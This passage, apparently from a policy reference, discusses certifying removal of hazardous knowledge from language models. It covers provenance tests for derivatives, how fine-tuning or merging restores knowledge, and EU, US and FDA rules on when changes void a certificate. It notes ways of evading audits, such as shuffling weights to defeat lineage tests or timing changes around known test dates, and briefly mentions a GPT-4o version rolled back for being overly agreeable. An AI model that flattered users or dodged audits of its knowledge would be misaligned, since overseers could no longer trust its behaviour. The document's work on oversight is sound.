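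Nobody has a complete count of the derivatives, because the hub doesn't require publishers to name a parent and doesn't check the names they give. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement in which more than 60 per cent of the hub's models had no documented parent. Some of those models have no parent, so the share of derivatives with an undeclared parent is unknown.

A declared parent can also mean different things. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the hub's fine-tuning label to include distillation, in which the parent may have supplied only answers for training. How well a removal persists in the derived model can differ greatly between the two cases.

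### Declarations and signed records

A declaration usually gives a name such as "Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B" without a digest, so it doesn't show which version of the files the derivative came from. Declarations can also be wrong. Ritch found several models on the hub whose stated parents may be incorrect. He also found a probable error in a benchmark for lineage tests. The benchmark lists one NVIDIA model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's documentation names a different parent.

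A signed build record is more precise. Tan and colleagues propose that it include:

- digests or versions of the training data, and the rule for sampling from it
- the training code and its settings
- the software environment and the type of processor
- the learning rate, batch size and random seeds
- the start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the digest of the finished model

If the record also gives the digest of the starting weights, anyone can trace a derivative back to the certified file. The signature shows who made these statements but doesn't prove that they are true. A maker could leave out a dataset, and repeating the training might not expose the omission, because the same seed can produce a different model on other hardware or software. The enclave that Schnabl and colleagues use for compression avoids this problem by signing the digests of the files it processed. In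 principle, an enclave could do the same for fine-tuning.

### Tests that compare weights

If a derivative's weights are public, an auditor can check its ancestry without help from its maker. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from separate random weights.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order. Anyone can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Two models trained separately have no reason to put similar units in the same positions, whereas a fine-tune normally keeps its parent's order. The tester can therefore shuffle one model's units T times and count b, the number of shuffled copies that resemble the other model at least as closely as the unshuffled one does. The p-value is

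p = (1 + b) / (T + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and measures how well the pairing preserves the original order. It gives much smaller p-values without shuffling.

The researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The test still worked on a model that had received 750 billion tokens of further training. A maker can defeat the test by shuffling the model's units after fine-tuning. A second version resists this and works across architectures, but its false-alarm rate is no longer guaranteed.

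Ritch's Spanner measures the distance between two models, even if they differ in size or tokenizer. The distance is zero for identical models and about 1.57 for unrelated ones. On a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, it detected 96.7 per cent of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. One of the two pairs it missed included a small Llama model that Meta had made by cutting down a larger one and then training the result at length by distillation. The other was the pair with the suspicious label.

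Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes. It can estimate the proportions in a merge using a regression on matching samples of the weights. For one published merge, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. An auditor might be able to use the same method to estimate how much of an unlearning edit remains in a merge, though Bin Adil and Aamir didn't try this.

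None of these tests can detect distillation into a student with fresh weights.

### Tests that compare answers

Some derivatives are available only as a hosted service, so an outsider can examine only their answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send random prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, and count how often the two models' answers begin with the same token. They report descent only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every unrelated control model.

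Across more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships it reported were real. The test needs good controls, because with only four random ones on the more varied of two benchmarks, fewer than one in ten reported relationships was real.

The test is also less reliable when the two models use different prompt formats. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reduces this problem by using 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently answers wrongly and that unrelated models rarely answer the same way. Across 770 pairs, it detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent for the older test. When every model received plain text without a chat template, the best older result rose to 81.6 per cent. The related pairs included distilled models, which the weight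 tests would miss.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether one model derives from another. A language model tends to remember recent training text better than earlier text, and traces of that order survive fine-tuning. The tester therefore checks whether the suspected derivative gives higher probabilities to text that the parent model saw later in training. If the parent's developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should show no such pattern, so the p-values are exact.

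The test needs the parent model's training data in the order it was used, which few companies publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test loses power after heavy fine-tuning if the tester can't prompt the suspect model and has only text it has already produced.

| Test | What the tester needs | Result | Derivatives studied |
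|---|---|---|---|
| Independence test, Zhu and colleagues | both models' weights | 69 of 69 related pairs found | fine-tunes, cut-down models |
| Spanner, Ritch | both models' weights | 96.7 per cent found at 1 per cent false alarms | fine-tunes, quantized, merged and spliced models |
| modelDNA, Bin Adil and Aamir | samples of the weights | 13 of 13 parents found, no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs | fine-tunes, quantized copies, merges |
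| Provenance test, Nikolić and colleagues | answers from both models and controls | 80–90 per cent found, 90–95 per cent of reports correct | mainly fine-tunes |
| Stemma, Zhang and colleagues | suspect's answers, parent's token scores | 87.8 per cent found at 1 per cent false alarms | fine-tunes, adapters, merges, quantized and distilled models |
| Training-order test, Kuditipudi and colleagues | suspect's token probabilities or answers, parent's ordered training data | p at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of over 40 models | fine-tunes, averages of fine-tunes |

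These error rates are good enough for investigating a particular model but not for checking every model on a hub. If nearly all 441,895 text-generation models were unrelated to the certified one, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 4,400 false reports. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the sole basis for attribution. Like Nikolić and colleagues, they also assume that the maker isn't trying to evade the test.

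### Why descent doesn't show removal

If the developer made the certified model by unlearning, a fine-tune of its unedited parent would probably also look related to the certified model. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a similar problem with a fine-tune that matches two versions of Mistral 7B about equally well, for which modelDNA reports a tie. Spanner can't determine which of two related models came first.

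Being certain that a model descends from the certified file wouldn't be enough to extend the certificate to it. In Ritch's measurements, 100 steps of fine-tuning moved a model a distance of 0.018, slightly less than the 0.020 for rounding to 8 bits. Removal usually survives 8-bit rounding, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo it. The distance measures how much the weights changed, so it can't show how the change affected the removed knowledge.

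Lineage records are more useful when an auditor later finds that the certified model still has the knowledge, because they show which other models to check first.

### A certificate for one file, or for a list

Under the strictest design, no derivative inherits the certificate, which covers only the files whose digests it names. Anyone can check whether a file is covered by computing its digest and comparing it with those named, without running a statistical test or trusting the model's maker. This design also fits the evidence best, since small changes to the weights can restore removed knowledge.

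The certificate may cover few of the copies people use. Bin Adil and Aamir describe GGUF files, most of which are compressed, as a large fraction of what people download. A derivative without a certificate may be safe, but its users have no evidence either way.

A second design adds a list of official derivatives, such as the developer's quantized versions and fine-tunes, which the auditor tests one by one. This covers more users and still relies on tests of actual files. At Mishra and Mehreen's pace, testing 100 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model would take 100 to 200 GPU-hours. The auditor could also test the most popular community versions, but could not keep up with every version uploaded to the hub.

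### An envelope of tested changes

The third design extends the certificate to files that don't exist yet. The auditor changes the parent model in stated ways, repeats the removal test, and certifies a range of changes, called an envelope. A hospital that fine-tuned the model within the envelope could rely on the certificate without testing for hazardous knowledge itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does something similar for medical devices. It can approve a device together with a plan for future changes, including retraining, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. But the manufacturer makes those changes and the plan sets acceptance criteria for each new version, and an envelope for open weights would have neither safeguard.

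Testing one fine-tuned copy is not enough to establish an envelope, because one checkpoint is a single sample from a recipe. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, define a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except chance: the base model, data, procedure, software, and the rules for what varies at random. In October 2026 they surveyed 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, and none of the published descriptions (model cards) reported how often the recipe failed.

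They then trained models to detect false answers, running each of 36 recipes 59 times. One recipe had a mean accuracy of 0.884, above the required 0.70, but 12 of its 59 runs fell below 0.70. Twenty-seven recipes would pass if judged by their means, but 15 of those failed in more than a tenth of their runs.

Choi and colleagues propose a recipe card that reports the number of runs N, the number of failures k, and an upper limit U on the true failure rate. The limit holds with confidence 1 − δ. If no run fails,

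U = 1 − δ^(1/N).

The card marks the claim as "established" only if U is no higher than a tolerance ε that the people responsible chose before the first run. With δ and ε both at 10 per cent, the claim needs at least 22 runs without a failure. With both at 5 per cent it needs at least 59, and with both at 1 per cent it needs at least 459.

### An example with ten million tokens

Suppose a developer has filtered hazardous biology out of a 7-billion-parameter model's training data. The envelope allows up to 10 million tokens of fine-tuning on either general instructions or code, with biology and chemistry screened out. The derived model's maker may train all the weights or an adapter, up to a stated learning rate, but may not merge in other models. The finished model must be in bf16, with any adapter merged in.

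Two kinds of data and two training methods make four recipes. In each run, the auditor uses a new seed and draws new examples from a large pool. The auditor tests the model at several points along the way, because recovery can peak before the end. For a chosen limit t on the hazardous-knowledge score, each recipe has to satisfy

Pr[the score exceeds t at any test] ≤ ε.

With δ and ε at 5 per cent, the auditor needs 59 clean runs of each recipe, or 236 in total. Because all four recipes must pass, the chance of approving an envelope that contains a bad recipe stays at or below 5 per cent.

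This rule would also reject most good envelopes. If each recipe failed in 1 per cent of runs, all 236 runs would be clean only about 9 per cent of the time. The auditor could instead run each recipe 181 times and accept up to four failures per recipe. The guarantee would be the same, and the same envelope would pass about 86 per cent of the time. At the speed of the fine-tuning test by O'Brien and colleagues, those 724 runs would take about 820 GPU-hours, not counting the knowledge tests.

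A 5 per cent tolerance may be too high for dangerous knowledge. If 1,000 people each made a derivative within the envelope, about 50 of the models could regain the knowledge and the claim would still be true. An envelope also can't stop someone who wants the knowledge back from training for longer or using hazardous text.

The kind of data is the hardest part of the envelope to define. Choi and colleagues' most reliable recipe never failed in 59 runs on its original task, but on two related tasks from the same benchmark, the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs and 5 of 29 runs. Strictly, then, the auditor's result covers only examples drawn from the auditor's pool. A maker with other data would have to assume that its data behaves similarly, which is the weakest part of the design.

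Their failures were models that learned too little, but failure here means recovering too much of the removed knowledge. There seems to be no published count of how often this happens across many runs of one fine-tuning recipe. For many edited models, the envelope might contain almost nothing, because even training on encyclopedia articles restores the knowledge. Models trained on filtered data are better candidates.

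### What the maker would have to disclose

To claim the certificate, the maker of a derivative would have to publish enough for others to check that it falls within the envelope:

- the digests of the starting file and the finished file
- the total number of training tokens, counting repeated passes
- the source of the data, its digest, and how the maker screened it
- the training method, learning rate and number format
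- every other model or adapter that contributed weights
- the number of runs, and how the maker chose which one to release

The token limit has to apply to the total used across the chain of models derived from the certified file. Otherwise three makers in a row could each use 10 million tokens and produce a model trained on three times the tested amount.

Current practice falls well short of this. In Choi and colleagues' random sample, 65 per cent of the model cards listed the training settings, but only 1.5 per cent reported results from more than one run.

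An auditor could check some of these statements against the weights. In Ritch's test on one family of models, the square of the Spanner distance closely followed the accumulated learning rate, so a derivative is suspect if it is much farther from its parent than its stated training would explain. The distance doesn't show what the training text was about. For confidential data, such as patients' records, Choi and colleagues suggest running the audit where the data are kept.

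### Retesting by the maker

The fourth design requires whoever makes a derivative to have it tested. The best argument for it is that the test covers the model people will use, after every change, so nobody has to predict how new data will affect a removal. A derivative that passes gets its own certificate, with its own digest.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider a legal duty of this kind for people who modify models. They note that modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, and that many don't know enough about the original model to find new risks. A general duty could burden small developers heavily. A duty on the original developer would be easier to enforce, but that developer can't foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues expect rules for original developers to be necessary, and would add targeted duties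 for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Another problem is that a removal test's questions are sensitive. Sending them to thousands of makers would spread hazardous material and let a maker train a model to fail them. Testing in an enclave, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, would keep the questions secret from the makers. Makers could submit models voluntarily, and a hub could reserve the "certified" label for those that passed.

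## Which changes should void a certificate?

Any change to a model's weights should at least suspend its removal certificate until an auditor has tested the new version, because small changes can bring removed knowledge back. A change outside the weights, such as a new filter, matters only if the certificate covers the whole service. Auditors could borrow several methods from regulators, who already have rules for products that change after approval, but the usual ways of deciding how much change is too much don't suit removed knowledge well.

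### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider must check it against those requirements in a "conformity assessment", and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, a change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose the assessment covered.

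The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory paragraph of the act, is broader. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The word "may" would matter a great deal for a removal certificate, because nobody knows whether a change has restored the removed knowledge until someone tests the changed model. A rule that required a proven effect would leave the old certificate in force until then.

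The act exempts some planned changes. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 43*, which predates an amendment of July 2026, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in advance in the initial assessment and the technical documentation.

CERRE uses a hiring tool to illustrate the difficulties. The customer might retrain the tool on the past year's applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate. Even replacing the model might not count as a substantial modification if the initial assessment had anticipated it. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly. A description broad enough to include a new model would make a removal certificate useless.

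The definition follows older EU product law. Under that law, a change is substantial, roughly, if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the risk, so that new protection is needed. After such a change, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. An auditor could apply the same principle and repeat only the removal tests.

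None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reports that the amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the duties start on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for systems in products with their own safety laws.

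They also won't cover most chatbots, because a general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk by default. CERRE points out that such systems lack an initial assessment to compare a changed version with. A removal certificate would provide that baseline, but only for the removed knowledge.

### General-purpose models and the one-third criterion

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots. Providers must document these models, and providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The act doesn't specify when a person who modifies such a model becomes a provider with the same duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do specify this, although they are not binding.

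Under the guidelines, an outside modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission uses computing power. If C is the number of operations used to train the original model, the modifier becomes a provider when

operations used for the modification > C / 3.

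A modifier who doesn't know C and can't estimate it uses a fixed figure of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The new provider then has to document only the modification. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, whether the customer or the host counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

The European Commission treats the original provider differently. It regards everything that provider does after the main training run starts, including later training, distillation, quantization and merging, as part of the life of one model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that the compute threshold never applies to the original provider.

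Suppose a provider removes hazardous knowledge from a model, gets a certificate, and then trains the model for another month. Under the guidelines it is still the same model, but the provider must keep its documentation current and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing the risks, so the old test results can't be assumed to still hold. The guidelines' definition of "the same model" determines who has which duties. A certificate that used this definition would cover versions that no auditor had seen, including quantized and merged ones.

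### Testing the compute criterion

A common estimate of the computation needed for training is six operations per parameter per token. For a model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time, fine-tuned on 250 million tokens, this gives

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10⁸) = 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The lower fixed threshold, a third of 10²³, is about 3.3 × 10²², or 7,400 times the computation Jin and colleagues needed to restore most of the hazardous biology score that Qwen3.5 had lost through unlearning. To reach it, they would have had to train on about 1.9 trillion tokens. If the original model had systemic risk and the modifier couldn't estimate that model's training computation, the threshold would be 100 times as high.

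Some changes need much less computation. Proud and Fram restored much of a model's removed Perl skill with eight training examples, and merging models involves no training.

The Commission wanted a figure that many small developers could check easily, and did not design the criterion to detect restored knowledge. It expects few current modifications to reach the figure. The underlying test is still a significant change in capabilities or risk, so a small fine-tune that restored knowledge of weapons could arguably meet it. But in its published answers about the guidelines, the Commission tells modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original computation. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a single graphics processor would reasonably conclude that the duties don't apply.

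A compute threshold at any level is therefore the wrong trigger for voiding a removal certificate. A threshold low enough to catch fine-tuning on eight examples would catch every fine-tune and still miss merges.

### Other rules for changed products

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to what a certificate needs. Companies that sign it write a model report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Examples include further training and access to new tools. If they make such a change deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the change. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when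 a model hasn't changed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in the developer's later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies. This lets a company choose a technically sensible test, but also lets it set its own threshold. An auditor could accept a developer's explanation of what changed, but should not let the developer decide whether the certificate remains valid.

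*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes an early form of the FDA's change plans for medical devices, in which the manufacturer lists the kinds of change it expects and specifies the methods for making and checking them. In its current guidance, the FDA asks for three documents: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and how updates reach users. A significant change outside the plan generally requires a new application.

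In the United States, the aviation regulator approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A later change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness, and all other changes are major. A company that doesn't hold the original certificate needs a supplemental type certificate to make a major change, such as turning a passenger plane into a freighter. The supplement refers to the original certificate and approves both the modification and its effect on the original design. If a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to re-examine almost the whole aircraft, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

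Williams and colleagues compare AI with several industries, including aviation. An aviation-style supplement to the certificate would suit a tested adapter or an official 4-bit version, because the auditor could certify the change without repeating the rest of the audit. Whoever installs two separately approved modifications in one aircraft has to determine that they are compatible. Similarly, two adapters that each pass a removal test could fail it when used together.

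### Claims about weights and claims about a service

Which changes matter depends on what the certificate claims. It might claim that a named weights file, in a stated number format, scores no more than 30 per cent on a test of hazardous biology. Or it might claim that users can't get this knowledge from a service, given its filters, tools and hidden instructions.

A service certificate gives a regulator more information about what users can obtain, but it is harder to keep up to date because many more parts can change. For an open-weight release, only a weights certificate makes sense, since each operator adds different software around the weights. A hosted provider could hold both kinds and lose just one of them.

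A service claim can become false even if nobody alters the model. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch patients afterwards. If a planned update by the vendor slightly changes what the risk scores mean, the monitoring system may work less well, even though its own software hasn't changed. A chatbot's search tool could cause the same kind of problem if its index grew to include hazardous papers. The digests of the weights, filters and search program would all stay the same.

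Auditors also have to decide when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system, for example when two cloud companies host one model. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act has no test of its own for this. He proposes that two systems are the same if they have the same function and the same requirements for working properly, and meet those requirements equally well. In his example, an authority buys face-recognition systems for two airports. The systems are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. If speed isn't among the requirements, they are the same system for the authority's purposes.

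This test could work for a service certificate but is risky for a certificate about weights. A model that never learned hazardous biology and a model whose edit merely hides it could both score 27 per cent. Ferrario's test would treat them as the same unless the requirements included resistance to fine-tuning, but their digests would differ.

### Voiding the certificate for any new digest

Under the simplest rule, a certificate covers only the digests it lists. Nobody has to judge whether a change was important, so a provider can't pass off a harmful change as routine maintenance.

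The rule adds little work for downloadable weights, especially if the certificate also lists a tensor digest that stays the same when the files are repackaged. It could add a great deal of work for a hosted service, because a digest of the whole configuration would change with every new filter and software patch. OpenAI's API returned 223 different configuration codes for the name gpt-4.1 in two months. If each code had needed its own certificate, an auditor would have had to issue more than three a day.

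The drawback of voiding a certificate is clearest with security fixes. Suppose a flaw in the serving software lets outsiders read other users' conversations. If patching it voids the certificate and a new audit takes two weeks, the provider has no certificate during that time. If customers' contracts require one, the provider has a reason to delay the patch. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, addresses this problem in an explanatory paragraph. A security update doesn't count as a substantial modification if it is meant to lower the security risk and doesn't change the product's purpose.

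### Voiding it only for changes that affect the claim

Auditors could instead void a certificate only when a change makes its claim false or doubtful. Providers could then patch software and fix ordinary bugs without delay, and auditors could focus on changes that might affect the claim. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification and the Code of Practice's update rule both work roughly this way.

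People who rely on the certificate would also receive fewer notices. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that disclosing every update would overwhelm users with information they can't use. They suggest sorting a system's measured performance into a few levels and treating a move between levels as a reason to escalate or reassess. In their example, a system whose accuracy falls slightly but stays above 0.9 remains at the top level. They would still disclose smaller changes that affect how much users should rely on the system.

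It is hard to find out whether a change affected the removed knowledge. Someone has to run the removal test on the changed model, which is most of the work this rule is supposed to save. The test can also miss an effect, because knowledge can become easier to recover without raising the score. The provider knows the most about the change but also has the most to lose from reporting it.

One answer is to decide in advance which kinds of change to treat as harmless. CERRE recommends that the EU publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes July 2026 guidance that addresses the same question for digital products and includes 67 practical examples across all its topics. Such lists make decisions predictable, but new techniques can outdate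 them.

### Exempting changes inside an approved plan

Under a plan like the FDA's, the provider and the auditor would agree on changes in advance. A plan might allow monthly training on customer-service conversations, up to a fixed number of tokens, with biology and chemistry screened out. The provider could release each new version as soon as it passed the agreed test, without negotiating a new certificate.

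The plan has to require a test of each version. Choi and colleagues distinguish checking a finished model, to decide whether to release it, from measuring a recipe's failure rate, to decide whether the recipe is worth using. A recipe includes its training data, so a fine-tuning service that trains one model for each customer uses a new recipe each time. A customer who supplies training data but has no test questions may not notice a failure. If the failure is restored knowledge of weapons, the customer has no reason to look for it.

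A plan takes a lot of work to prepare because the auditor has to test the allowed changes before anyone needs them. A narrow plan will soon be too restrictive, and a broad one can permit changes that the auditor never properly examined. A plan can't describe a security flaw that nobody has found, but it can allow a category of emergency patches that don't change the weights or the number format.

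### Retesting on a calendar

An auditor could also repeat the tests at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. This is the only one of the four approaches that doesn't depend on anyone noticing or reporting a change, so it can catch faults that the provider doesn't know about. It also never delays a security fix, and providers can budget for it.

Calendar testing can also catch small changes that add up. If a rule allows each update to raise the hazardous-knowledge score by one percentage point, a model that began at 27 per cent could score 37 per cent after ten updates without breaking the rule. CERRE suggests that the EU consider periodic reassessments to catch this kind of drift, although it warns about the added burden. The suggestion is notable because, in the same paper, CERRE generally favours keeping routine updates outside the substantial-modification rules, and the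 paper belongs to a series that companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or advised.

The main weakness is the time between tests. If a fault appears at a random moment and persists, six-monthly tests will leave it in place for three months on average. A temporary fault will probably escape altogether. OpenAI rolled back its overly agreeable GPT-4o within about four days. The chance that a single test on a random day in a six-month period would fall within those four days is

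4 / 182 ≈ 2 per cent.

More frequent tests would help, but auditing an unchanged file every month would waste money and use up secret questions. A provider that knows the test date can prepare for it, so the auditor should choose the date and not announce it.

### A proposal for each kind of change

These four approaches work better together. Digests can detect changes, and a published table can set how each kind affects the certificate. A plan can speed up predictable updates, and surprise tests can check for unreported changes. The table below is this reference's proposal, and no regulator has adopted it.

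"Stands" means the certificate covers the changed version without a new test. "Suspended" means nobody should rely on the certificate for that version until the auditor has repeated the removal test and added the new digest. "Void" means the changed version needs a full audit and a new certificate. In every case, an unaltered copy of the original file keeps its weights certificate.

| Change | Certificate for weights | Certificate for a service | Reason |
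|---|---|---|---|
| Repackaged file | stands | stands | The tensor digest, settings, tokenizer and chat template still match. |
| New kernel, same number format | stands | stands | It changes rounding during the calculation but not the stored weights. |
| Quantization | suspended | suspended | Rounding the weights can undo an edit, especially at 4 bits. |
| System prompt | stands | suspended | New instructions can change what the model reveals but not what its weights hold. |
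| Filter | stands | suspended, unless it only adds blocks | A looser filter can expose knowledge that the weights still hold. |
| Retrieval or tools | stands | void | A search tool can supply facts that are missing from the weights. |
| Adapter | void | void | The calculation uses new weights, although the certified file is the same. |
| Further training | void, or suspended under an approved plan | void, or suspended under an approved plan | Even unrelated text can restore knowledge that an edit only hid. |
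| Merge | void | void | It can dilute the edit or add weights from a model that has the knowledge. |
| Routing to another model | stands | void, unless the certificate already lists that model | The answer comes from weights that the audit may not have covered. |

If a provider makes several changes at once, the certificate is subject to the strictest effect that any one of them would have alone. The auditor doesn't need to test two changes together if each alone would leave the certificate in force, but should test any combination that includes a change that would suspend it.

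Some of these choices are debatable, such as letting the certificate stand after a new kernel. This assumes that slightly different rounding won't bring back removed knowledge. No experiment described here tested this directly, but honest runs on different hardware usually choose the same tokens, and security patches would otherwise have to wait. The auditor can repeat a small part of the removal test afterwards. If the new kernel stores weights or intermediate values in fewer bits, the change belongs in the row for quantization.

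The exception for filters covers only a rule that blocks an additional list of requests and changes nothing else. A retrained filter may block more requests overall but let through some that the old one stopped, so its provider should wait for a retest before relying on the certificate.

Quantization only suspends the certificate, because it introduces no new training data and the auditor can repeat the same questions on the quantized model. Further training usually needs a fuller audit. The auditor has to examine the new data and retest how easily fine-tuning restores the knowledge, because the earlier results came from different weights. An approved plan would cover the data and training method in advance, so the auditor would only have to test the finished version.

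Routing doesn't have to count against a provider, since a service that sends dangerous questions to a weaker model may be safer than one that doesn't. Its certificate should list both models and the rule for choosing between them, and the auditor should test each model.

### Retests and emergency fixes

A suspension needs a deadline, or it could last indefinitely while customers kept treating the service as certified. The certificate could become void for the changed version after 30 days without a retest. In the retest, the auditor should compare the score with the limit in the original certificate, not with the previous version's score, so that small increases across versions can't add up past that limit.

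Frequent retests also give a bad version more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a model that is over the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing one test. If a provider submits 14 such versions, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 per cent.

The auditor should therefore use fresh questions each time, count failed attempts, publish the number, and require a stricter result after each failure.

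The provider should be able to release an emergency fix, such as a change to a faulty filter, even if it would suspend the certificate, and notify the auditor later the same day. Customers would see that the service was being retested, and their contracts could allow it to keep running for a short period. Returning to an earlier certified version is even faster, if nobody has since found a fault in it.

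A provider must be better off reporting honestly than staying silent. If it promptly reports a change or a newly discovered bug, the table should apply as written. But if it hides a change that would have suspended the certificate, the certificate should become void even if the changed model later passes. Without that penalty, a provider could release every change quietly and report only the ones an auditor was likely to find.
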